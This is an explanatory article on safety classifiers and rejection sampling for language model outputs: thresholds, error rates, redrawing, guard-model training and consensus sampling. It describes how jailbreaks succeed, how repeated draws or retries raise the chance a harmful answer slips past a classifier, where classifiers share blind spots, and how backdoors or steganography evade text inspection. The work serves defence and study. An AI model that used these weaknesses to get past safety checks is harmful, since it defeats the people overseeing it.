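# Rejection sampling and classifier gating as defences against harmful language model outputs

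## What a safety gate is and how it is judged

A safety gate checks a language model's output before it reaches the user. A safety classifier, often a second, smaller model, scores the text for harmfulness, and the user sees the text only if the score is low enough. Developers add gates because the more basic defence, training the model itself to refuse harmful requests, usually works but sometimes fails.

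The two defences can be separated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that run the same trained model. Fable 5.1, which is on general release, has classifiers that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted customers, has looser safeguards.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are the model's activations. From the last layer's activations the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

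p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again, so the same prompt can give different answers. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often lower-scoring tokens are drawn. Suppose a harmful request leaves two plausible first tokens, "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and "Sure", and "I" scores 5 points higher. "Sure" comes up in about 0.7% of draws at temperature 1 and about 0.005% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, so "Sure" should never appear.

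A commercial service can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this remaining variation to server load. Load changes how many requests the hardware processes together, which changes the order in which it adds rounded numbers. The resulting small differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

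Refusal training shifts these probabilities towards refusal but does not reduce the rest to zero, and softmax never outputs an exact zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that one randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They found many queries for which it was below 1% but above zero. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A service that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will produce about one harmful answer a day on average.

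Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful output remains after refusal training. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests from five small open models that had gone through safety training. None of the requests used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusal training). With a single temperature-0 answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 draws at temperature 1, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. The corresponding figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

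An automated judge marked the answers, and even a tiny error rate matters over 10,000 draws per request. If the judge wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to get at least one harmful answer even if the model always refused. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs much less often than that, unless it misclassifies some models' refusals more often than others'.

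Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that answers changed over far fewer draws. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and sorted the answers into refusal, partial help and compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, changed category at least once across the 20 runs. With temperature fixed at 1.0, changing only the seed changed the category for 12% to 24% of prompts. Much of this instability was in mild cases, though. Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, while the few self-harm prompts rarely changed category.

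All of these models are small. Developers of large commercial models publish their own rates. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* (August 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responds harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that break the usage rules, so about one in 80 does not get a harmless response. Later models have not consistently improved on this. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Because models still fail on some requests, there is a case for a second check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the general policy as several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not decide the outcome.

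### The rule, its position and its response

Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and s(x, y) for the classifier's score, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance of harm. The operator picks a threshold τ. The gate is then one line:

show y if s(x, y) < τ; otherwise flag it

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) defines a filtered model in this form, with a refusal replacing any flagged answer. An operator can usefully adjust the threshold only if the classifier outputs a score rather than just a label. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gets this score from a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to act as a safety classifier. The score is the probability that the guard model's first token is "unsafe" rather than "safe".

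A gate can check the prompt before the model writes anything, so the score depends on x alone. It can check the finished answer, which gives the classifier the full text but makes the user wait. It can also rescore an answer as tokens arrive, so that the system can stop partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combined a gate on the prompt with one on the answer in progress to protect Anthropic's Claude models. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a gate can check that text too. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, has separate verdicts for the prompt, the reasoning and the final response.

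When a gate flags a prompt or an answer, the operator has to choose what happens next. Blocking returns a refusal at the first flag. Rejection sampling discards the flagged answer and draws new ones until one passes or the system reaches a limit. It relies on the randomness of sampling, which can produce a harmful answer on one draw and a harmless one on the next. Fallback passes the request to another model, usually a less capable one. Rejection sampling is an option only for answers, since a flagged prompt would be the same on a second try. Some papers use "rejection sampling" to mean plain blocking.

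### Counting the errors

Every verdict falls into one of four cells. The counts in this table are invented, for 10,000 answers of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed) |
| Harmless (9,900) | 99 (wrongly flagged) | 9,801 (rightly shown) |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (90 out of 100 in the table, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (99 out of 9,900, or 1%). Some papers, including *TRACE*, use the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses (10% in the table). The true-positive and false-negative rates always add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other.

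Neither rate is the probability that a flagged answer is harmful. The classifier in the table flags 189 answers, and 99 of those are harmless. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is low, because harmless answers outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1.

These rates describe only the classifier, not the whole system that users deal with. A false refusal, or over-refusal, is any harmless request that ends in a refusal, even if the model's own training caused it and no gate was involved. A false positive on an answer need not lead to a false refusal, because a redrawn answer may pass or a fallback model may reply. If the system blocks flagged answers instead, every harmless answer that the gate flags becomes a false refusal. To isolate the gate's share of refusals, Sharma and colleagues compared refusals on the same traffic with and without the gate.

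The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer. For a gate that checks answers and blocks at the first flag, this rate is the share of attacks that the model would answer harmfully, multiplied by the share of those answers that the classifier misses. Sharma and colleagues built a large set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, of which 86% succeeded against a Claude model with refusal training alone and fewer than 5% succeeded when gates on the prompt and answer were added. The gates therefore stopped more than 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

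An attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers used and how they graded the answers. On prompts that Sharma and colleagues collected from human testers, refusal training alone held the rate to about 14%. They suspect the rate was this low because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, so the answers scored poorly against the original questions. Comparing 14% with 86% is therefore a poor way to judge the models.

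### Moving the threshold

One classifier offers a whole range of error rates, depending on τ. The ten scores below are invented.

| Score | In truth | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.50 | τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | flag | flag | flag |
| 0.80 | harmful | flag | flag | flag |
| 0.70 | harmless | pass | flag | flag |
| 0.60 | harmful | pass | flag | flag |
| 0.40 | harmless | pass | pass | flag |
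| 0.30 | harmless | pass | pass | flag |
| 0.20 | harmless | pass | pass | flag |
| 0.15 | harmful | pass | pass | flag |
| 0.10 | harmless | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.05 | harmless | pass | pass | pass |
| True-positive rate | | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | | 0% | 17% | 67% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the gate lets through two of the four harmful answers and withholds none of the six harmless ones. At 0.15, it blocks all four harmful answers but also withholds four harmless ones. No threshold avoids both errors, because one harmless answer scores 0.70, higher than two of the harmful ones.

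Researchers choose τ in several ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives two thresholds for each classifier it examines. One maximises the Youden index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate; in the table, that threshold is τ = 0.50. The other is the lowest score of any known harmful example, 0.15 in the table. This threshold catches every harmful example in the existing data but could miss a new one that scores, for example, 0.12. The Bangla prompt filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) has a standard refusal threshold of 0.43, which balances the two types of error, and an alternative of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harm. It also sends prompts to review when the classifier assigns too low a probability to its most likely label.

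Sharma and colleagues set fixed limits on false positives, then tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was at most half a percentage point of added false positives on multi-turn conversations from a public collection of chats.

A limit on false positives that holds on test data can fail in use. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) propose a calibration step that caps the rate at which legitimate inputs trigger an intervention, provided that new inputs resemble the calibration data. A change in what ordinary users ask would void this guarantee. In their test on emails, 2% of which were phishing, the step avoided 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails (confidence interval 10 to 43). They also found that scores from prompting a language model took only 10 or 11 distinct values,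 which leaves few settings for an operator who wants a very low false-positive rate.

Ball and Haupt put the trade-off in terms of cost. Read the score t as the true probability of harm. Count a harmful answer shown as a loss of 1, a harmless answer withheld as a loss of λ, and any answer shown as worth u to the user. Showing the answer then has an expected value of u − t, and withholding it −(1 − t)λ. Setting the two equal gives a break-even threshold:

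τ = (u + λ) / (1 + λ)

If u and λ are each a tenth, so that a harmful answer weighs ten times as much as either, τ is about 0.18. If each is a thousandth, τ is about 0.002. A gate against weapons instructions can therefore sensibly be far stricter than one against rude language. With u held constant, the expected value falls as the score rises to the threshold and increases beyond it, so a gate does worst on borderline answers. The calculation assumes that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm, but a working classifier may not be that well calibrated.

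Moving τ reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because they had tuned it for robustness above all. Their later method used a broader description of harmless content, more varied training data and recalibrated thresholds, and it cut false positives to about 1.74% for the same subject area. Fewer of the testers' attacks succeeded against it, although they had designed those attacks for the prototype. Developers still have to choose how strict a classifier should be. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers and accepted that they would block some benign work.

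### Where steering differs

A gate determines whether the user sees a text but does not change the model that wrote it. Activation steering changes what the model writes by altering its activations during generation, for instance by adding a fixed vector at one layer. It can steer a model away from harmful answers or towards them. Angell and colleagues steered their models towards harmful answers so that rare failures would occur often enough to be counted.

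## Refusing at the first flag or drawing again

Blocking and rejection sampling are the same procedure with different limits n on the number of draws:

1. Draw an answer y from the model for the prompt x.
2. Score it. If s(x, y) < τ, show y and stop.
3. Otherwise discard y. If the model has made fewer than n draws, go back to step 1.
4. After n flagged draws, refuse.

A gate that allows only one draw (n = 1) is blocking, and one with a higher limit is rejection sampling. Redrawing helps little at temperature 0. Larsen found that only 5% to 12% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, changed category across five runs at that setting, and some of those changes were errors by the judge.

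### The formulas

Take a single prompt and assume for now that the draws are independent. Let h be the chance that a draw is harmful, t the classifier's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. A draw can pass the gate in two ways. It can be harmful and slip past the classifier, with probability h(1 − t), or it can be harmless and escape a false alarm, with probability (1 − h)(1 − f). The acceptance probability is the sum:

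a = h(1 − t) + (1 − h)(1 − f)

The classifier flags a draw with probability q = 1 − a, so the system refuses with probability qⁿ. The chance of showing harm is h(1 − t) on the first draw and q · h(1 − t) on the second, which happens only after a flag. Adding up all n draws gives

P(harm shown) = h(1 − t) · (1 + q + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = [h(1 − t) / a] · (1 − qⁿ)

The sum 1 + q + … + qⁿ⁻¹ is also the average number of draws per request. The chance of showing a harmful output is therefore the chance per draw, h(1 − t), times the average number of draws. With no limit on draws, the average is 1/a and the chance of showing a harmful output is h(1 − t)/a.

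The chance of showing a harmless answer grows by the same factor, so the ratio of harmful to harmless answers shown is the same as under blocking. Redrawing replaces refusals with answers in that same ratio.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that draws many solutions to a task and submits one that a checker accepts. The results also hold with harmful outputs in place of wrong answers, including the ceiling that no number of draws can exceed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already argued that redrawing cannot reduce a checker's rate of passing wrong answers. In their coding experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that number the loss from wrong answers outweighed the gain from right ones.

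Redrawing changes the model's behaviour in a simple way. With unlimited draws, an answer that the classifier flags gets probability zero, and an answer that had probability p(y) and passes now has probability p(y)/a. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new distribution. Here the ratio is 1/a for every answer that can still appear, so

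KL = ln(1/a) = −ln a

A gate that passes every draw has a divergence of 0, and one that passes half has a divergence of 0.69. The answers that pass keep their relative probabilities.

Drawing again takes extra computation because the model writes answers that nobody sees. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, describe the trade-off for outputs that must obey a formal rule, such as test programs or molecules. Forcing every token to obey the rule takes little computation but distorts the distribution, whereas plain rejection sampling preserves the distribution but wastes computation. Their method stores the continuations that broke the rule and removes their probability from later draws. It suits rules whose violations can be detected in the first few tokens. A classifier that judges only whole answers rules out one text at a time, so the method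 would save much less computation. *C-SafeGen* (2026) treats redrawing whole answers as often computationally infeasible and instead goes back and redraws one claim at a time.

### An ordinary prompt and a jailbroken one

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (t = 0.95, f = 0.01). Suppose also that an ordinary prompt leads to a harmful answer 2% of the time (h = 0.02) and a successful jailbreak 90% of the time (h = 0.9). With these invented values, the formulas give the following results.

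| Draws allowed | Ordinary: harm shown | Ordinary: refused | Jailbroken: harm shown | Jailbroken: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (blocking) | 0.100% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 0.103% | 0.08% | 8.4% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 0.103% | 0.002% | 11.6% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 0.103% | 0.00007% | 14.5% | 53.7% |
| No limit | 0.103% | 0% | 31% | 0% |

For the ordinary prompt, redrawing adds little computation. The acceptance probability is 0.971, so the system needs 1.03 draws on average. The KL divergence is 0.03, and the harm rate stays at about 0.1%. Allowing up to three draws nearly eliminates refusals. About two-thirds of the refusals under blocking come from answers that were actually harmful, and redrawing helps in those cases too, because the user gets a harmless answer to the same prompt.

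For the jailbroken prompt, the acceptance probability is 0.144, so unlimited redrawing takes about seven draws on average and has a KL divergence of 1.94. Each extra draw is another chance for the model to produce a harmful answer that the classifier misses. Allowing up to four draws results in a harmful answer being shown more than three times as often as refusing at the first flag.

Redrawing is therefore better than blocking only when the model is mostly safe. When it is not, blocking has the advantage, but only on a single request. An attacker who sends the same jailbroken prompt four times to a blocking system has a 17% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, slightly more than the 14.5% from one request with four draws. Blocking helps most when the operator also limits retries or acts on accounts that collect flags.

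How bad a harmful answer is matters as well. Suppose showing one does w times as much damage as a harmless answer does good. Ignoring the cost of computation, showing whatever passes the gate is worthwhile when

(1 − h)(1 − f) > w · h(1 − t)

With the classifier above and w = 10, this holds for any prompt with h below about 66%. With w = 1,000, which might suit weapons instructions, it holds only for h below about 1.9%, so even the ordinary prompt narrowly fails. The condition does not depend on the limit n, so an operator who knew h for each prompt would either redraw until something passed or refuse before the first draw. A limit of two or three makes sense only because the operator does not know h.

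### When the same prompt keeps triggering flags

A flag on an answer makes it more likely that the prompt is a jailbreak. If 99% of prompts are ordinary and 1% are jailbreaks, 0.15% of the first draws that pass are harmful. After one flag, the chance that the prompt is a jailbreak rises from 1% to 23%, and 1.4% of the second draws that pass are harmful. After two flags, the chance is 90%, and 18% of the third draws that pass are harmful. Most of the benefit of drawing again comes from the second draw, which cuts refusals of ordinary prompts from 2.9% to 0.08%. With this mix of prompts, an operator would have good reason to stop after two draws.

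That calculation still treats all ordinary prompts as alike. Real classifiers often react to a topic. A pharmacist who asks which doses of a drug are toxic will get answers full of the same alarming words however often the model redraws. If each prompt has its own flag rate q, the share of prompts refused after n draws is the average of qⁿ over all prompts:

refusal rate after n draws = average of qⁿ

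This is never lower than the overall flag rate raised to the power n, and it can be far higher. If the overall flag rate is still 2.9%, but 1% of prompts always trigger a flag and the rest do so 1.9% of the time, three draws leave 1.0% of prompts refused. That is about 400 times the 0.002% from the independent calculation. Further draws would only waste computation, because the prompts that always trigger a flag would still be refused.

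Measured data on repeated draws are uneven in this way. Iyengar looked at a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematics problems. The model solved an average problem on 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them at least once, but the measured success rates per problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Iyengar's experiment measured correctness, but Larsen reports a similar pattern for harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied in 5.9% of its answers overall, but its mean compliance rate for requests for copyrighted text was 45.9%. A value of h that suits one prompt is therefore badly wrong for another.

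The classifier's misses also cluster on certain prompts. A jailbreak may lead the model to phrase harmful answers in a way that the classifier rarely catches. If t drops to 0.5 for such a prompt while h stays at 0.9, the user sees a harmful answer 45% of the time with blocking and 82% of the time with unlimited redrawing.

An operator could run more classifiers on each answer instead of drawing more answers, but classifiers share blind spots. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so a majority vote would accept them too. According to Iyengar, with many draws, voting raises the share of bad answers among those accepted if and only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of bad answers by more than that of good ones. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics benchmark but not on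 GPQA, a set of hard science questions. An operator therefore has to test on labelled examples whether more votes help or hurt.

### An early test on stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, built a full redrawing system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The models are long out of date, but few later experiments measure redrawing in as much detail. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to injure any character or worsen an existing injury. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters scored each candidate. The system drew up to 100 candidates and returned nothing if none passed.

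The researchers looked for the lowest, and therefore strictest, threshold at which people would still like the filtered sentences about as much as the unfiltered ones. They asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences and required the lower end of the confidence interval for the filtered system's win rate to stay above 48%, where 50% means equal quality. They settled on thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so a sentence passed only if the classifier's estimated chance of injury was about 0.2% or less.

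The researchers trained four versions of the classifier, three of them with added examples that people had written to fool earlier versions. On 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries, each version missed two or three of the injuries and flagged about a quarter of the harmless snippets (24.5% to 27.8%). That false-positive rate would have made the product unusable if the system had refused at every flag. With redrawing, readers preferred the filtered sentences in 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, so the filter made little difference to them.

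Flags clustered by prompt here as well. The classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50% to 60% of the candidates drawn during rejection sampling, because prompts with high flag rates needed more draws and so accounted for more of the candidates. Each accepted sentence therefore took 2 to 2.5 draws on average, compared with 1.3 if every prompt had the same flag rate.

This clustering also complicates the estimate of how often injuries get through. Prompts whose continuations mostly fail are underrepresented among the test snippets that pass. In use, the system keeps drawing for those prompts until a continuation passes, so they appear at full frequency. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by drawing 100 continuations for each prompt and weighting the prompt by the inverse of its acceptance rate. Their estimates ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 injuries per 100,000 sentences shown.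 The rate for single draws was 2.0 per 100,000, based on two misses among 100,033. Redrawing therefore added little risk, as expected from the formula for a generator that writes an injury only 2.4% of the time. The estimates are rough because there were so few misses, and the researchers warn that the true rate could be substantially higher.

Training on the deceptive examples made no measurable difference to these rates, but it made the classifier harder to fool on purpose. Contractors with an editing tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13. Because they could rewrite both the prompt and the continuation, these times show how hard the classifier is to fool, not how likely the story model is to write a continuation that fools it.

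Redrawing suits story continuation because a story can continue in many harmless ways, so the reader loses nothing if the classifier rejects a quarter of them. But a factual question may have only one useful answer. If the classifier rejects that answer, redrawing will produce a vaguer one or none.

### Ranking instead of a threshold

In the same year, Anthropic researchers used the term "rejection sampling" for a method that has no threshold. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to try to get chat models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, to produce harmful text. At every turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which gives each answer a harmlessness score. Their rejection-sampling system drew 16 answers,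 ranked them by that score and showed the worker the two least harmful.

A binary gate checks whether an answer is good enough, whereas ranking selects the best of those drawn. Ranking therefore always shows an answer, even if all 16 are bad. With h = 0.9, all 16 draws are harmful 19% of the time. Since the system showed two answers, at least one of them would be harmful 51% of the time, even with a perfect ranker. Ranking also needs 16 draws on every turn, although the model can make them in parallel. The gate in the ordinary case above averages 1.03 draws.

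Ranking shifts the model's behaviour even when every answer is harmless. If a system shows the top-ranked answer out of n, and answers rarely repeat or tie, the KL divergence from the original model is close to ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 16 that is 1.84, compared with 0.03 for the gate on the ordinary prompt. The gate leaves harmless answers in their original proportions, while ranking selects the most cautious of 16 harmless answers.

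The ranking system was the hardest of the four types to attack at every model size, according to the workers' ratings. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that this was because its answers were evasive. At the largest size, its average harmlessness score matched that of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model during training for answers people prefer. Harmful answers still got through both systems. The preference model that ranked the answers also produced the harmlessness scores, so the workers' ratings are better evidence.

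More draws do not necessarily fix a ranker either. By Iyengar's formula, as the number of draws grows, the chance of harm under ranking approaches the share of harmful answers among those with the very best scores. A harmful answer that the scorer rates as perfectly safe will eventually be drawn and selected.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) combines the two methods by applying rejection sampling to single tokens. The system draws K candidates for the next token, and a small classifier uses the model's activations to predict whether each would lead to a safe finished answer. The system adds the first candidate that scores above a threshold, which preserves the model's relative probabilities among the tokens that pass. If all K fail, it adds the highest-scoring candidate instead of refusing, and so gives up the protection of a refusal.

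### Sampling with guarantees

The protection from every method described so far depends on t, which nobody can measure for attacks that do not exist yet. Some researchers have replaced the safety classifier with an acceptance test that gives a mathematical bound for every possible prompt.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions. Beside the main model L they run a guide model G, usually much smaller, which they train only on text from the permitted subject. The main model draws an answer y of N tokens, and the system accepts it if

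log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

Otherwise it draws again, up to T times, and then abstains. The idea is that an answer on the permitted subject is fairly likely under both models, while an answer about tax fraud is likely only under the main model. In one example, the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide model gives 0.05 per token to text on the subject and 0.01 to other text. The log ratio is 1 bit per token for permitted text and 3.3 bits for other text, so a threshold of k = 2 separates them.

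For any prompt x, the chance that the system outputs a particular answer y is at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y)

This bound does not depend on the prompt, because the prompt is not an input to the guide. A jailbreak can change what the main model writes but not the probability the guide assigns to the result. For a ten-token answer in the example, the bound is about T in 100 trillion. It grows in proportion to T, so here too every extra draw reduces safety somewhat. The main limitation is that the bound covers one answer at a time. A forbidden topic has too many possible answers to sum over, so Emde and colleagues check the bound on a sample of forbidden texts. The approach also needs a subject narrow enough to train a guide on, which rules out a general assistant.

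Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start from harms that no inspection of the text can find. A model could hide a secret message in an innocent-looking picture (steganography), or plant a flaw in a long program. Their algorithm compares several models instead of judging the text. It takes k models, a number s of them that the operator assumes to be safe, without knowing which, and a limit of R rounds. Each round goes as follows:

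1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.

If the algorithm accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains. With three models and s = 2, it always accepts a drawn answer that all three models give the same probability. If one model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.0001 each, the acceptance probability is about 1 in 3,000, so the algorithm almost never outputs an answer that only one model would write.

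The safety proof starts with one round, in which the chance of drawing y is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest. Summed over any set of harmful answers, this is at most the average risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times that average risk. The bound holds for every definition of harm, even one that nobody has written down.

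The probability of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance of acceptance in one round. To keep this probability low, Kalai and colleagues also assume that most of the models are safe and that the safe ones overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never give the same answer. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Guaranteeing abstention below 5% then takes 29 rounds, which raises the bound on harm to 29 times the safe models' average risk. That is tolerable if the average risk is one in a billion, but if it is one in 20, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

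The method's weak point is its reliance on overlap between the models' outputs. Two harmless models may phrase things differently at every step, and these differences multiply, so overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. The method therefore suits short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions better than essays. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing for overlap, for instance by having large models supply hints to a small trusted model that writes the answer. They also expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models at once, while some jailbreaks already work on many models.

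Their image experiment tested the mechanism under easy conditions. For 30 prompts, two sources drew ordinary pictures and a third hid a made-up credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would produce a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 0% with four. With only 30 prompts, the data are compatible with true rates of up to 12% for both hidden numbers and abstention after four rounds. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely, unlike separately trained models.

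*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to keep rejected candidates. When the rounds run out, the algorithm flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the candidates that came closest to acceptance. Users get fewer refusals, but some of the answers they see have already failed the test, so the proof by Kalai and colleagues does not cover them.

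## How the safety classifier is built and trained

The true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f in the formulas above depend on how developers build the classifier. They first write a policy that defines harmful content and label examples according to it. They then fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on one narrow task) on the labelled examples. Finally, they read a score from the model's output and choose a threshold.

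### Llama Guard

Meta released the guard model Llama Guard in December 2023. Newer models have overtaken it but share much of its design. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) starts from a policy with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Guidelines define what breaks the policy within each category. For example, when a user mentions wanting to hurt themselves, even a kind reply breaks the policy if it lacks links to health resources.

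Meta took the opening prompts for its training and test examples from data that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. An internal Llama model wrote answers, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's red team, staff who attack systems to find weaknesses, then labelled each prompt and each answer. This gave 13,997 pairs, three-quarters of them for training. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm.

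Each training example is a text with four parts: the policy, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's, the conversation, and the required output format. Llama Guard learns to write "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and the probability of "unsafe" is its score, as in *OpenGuardrails*. After "unsafe" it adds a line listing the categories violated. If every other token has a negligible probability, the softmax formula at temperature 1 reduces to

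s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_unsafe − z_safe)))

so a lead of 2 points for "unsafe" gives a score of 0.88, and a tie gives 0.5.

Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can delete a category their product does not need. A model trained on only one policy might ignore the deletion, so Inan and colleagues altered the policy in some of the training examples. They either removed categories that the example did not violate and kept the label, or removed every category that it did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise them.

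Meta measured Llama Guard's performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the true-positive rate, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.764. That comparison favours Llama Guard, because the labels follow Meta's policy. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's tool scored 0.856 and Llama Guard scored 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category to Llama Guard's input raised its score there to 0.872 without retraining.

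### More data and a third grade

Training sets have grown much larger since then. *TRACE* lists 2.8 million examples for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard model, 200 times as many as Llama Guard had. Llama Guard's policy has also broadened in later versions. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes a version that works in eight languages and follows a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

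Safety classifiers need so many training examples that developers use language models to write and label most of them. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba trained its guard model on 1.19 million examples covering nine fixed categories. Language models wrote prompts from lists of keywords. The team paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not learn to flag the phrase "how to make". Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those from base models, which have not had that training. Several Qwen models then voted on each label.

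Qwen3Guard has three grades instead of two. Between "safe" and "unsafe" is "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's rules. An operator can treat this grade as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The data contained few such examples, so the team generated the label from disagreement:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. On each half, train one strict and one loose classifier by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples.
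3. Have both classifiers label the other half.
4. Mark an example "controversial" where they disagree.

The Qwen team reports results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the share of harmful answers in the test set. The hypothetical classifier from the first section, which caught 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, has an F1 of 62% when 1% of answers are harmful and 94% when half are. A high F1 on a benchmark with a large share of harmful items is therefore weak evidence of high precision on ordinary traffic.

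The choice of mode makes a large difference. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. In either mode alone, the average for English prompts is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the best rival, PolyGuard. The team reports an average of 90.0 by taking the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator has to pick one mode in advance. Qwen3Guard has a clearer lead on answers, where the 4-billion-parameter version averages 83.6 in strict mode and the best rival averages 79.9.

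### Policies written by the operator

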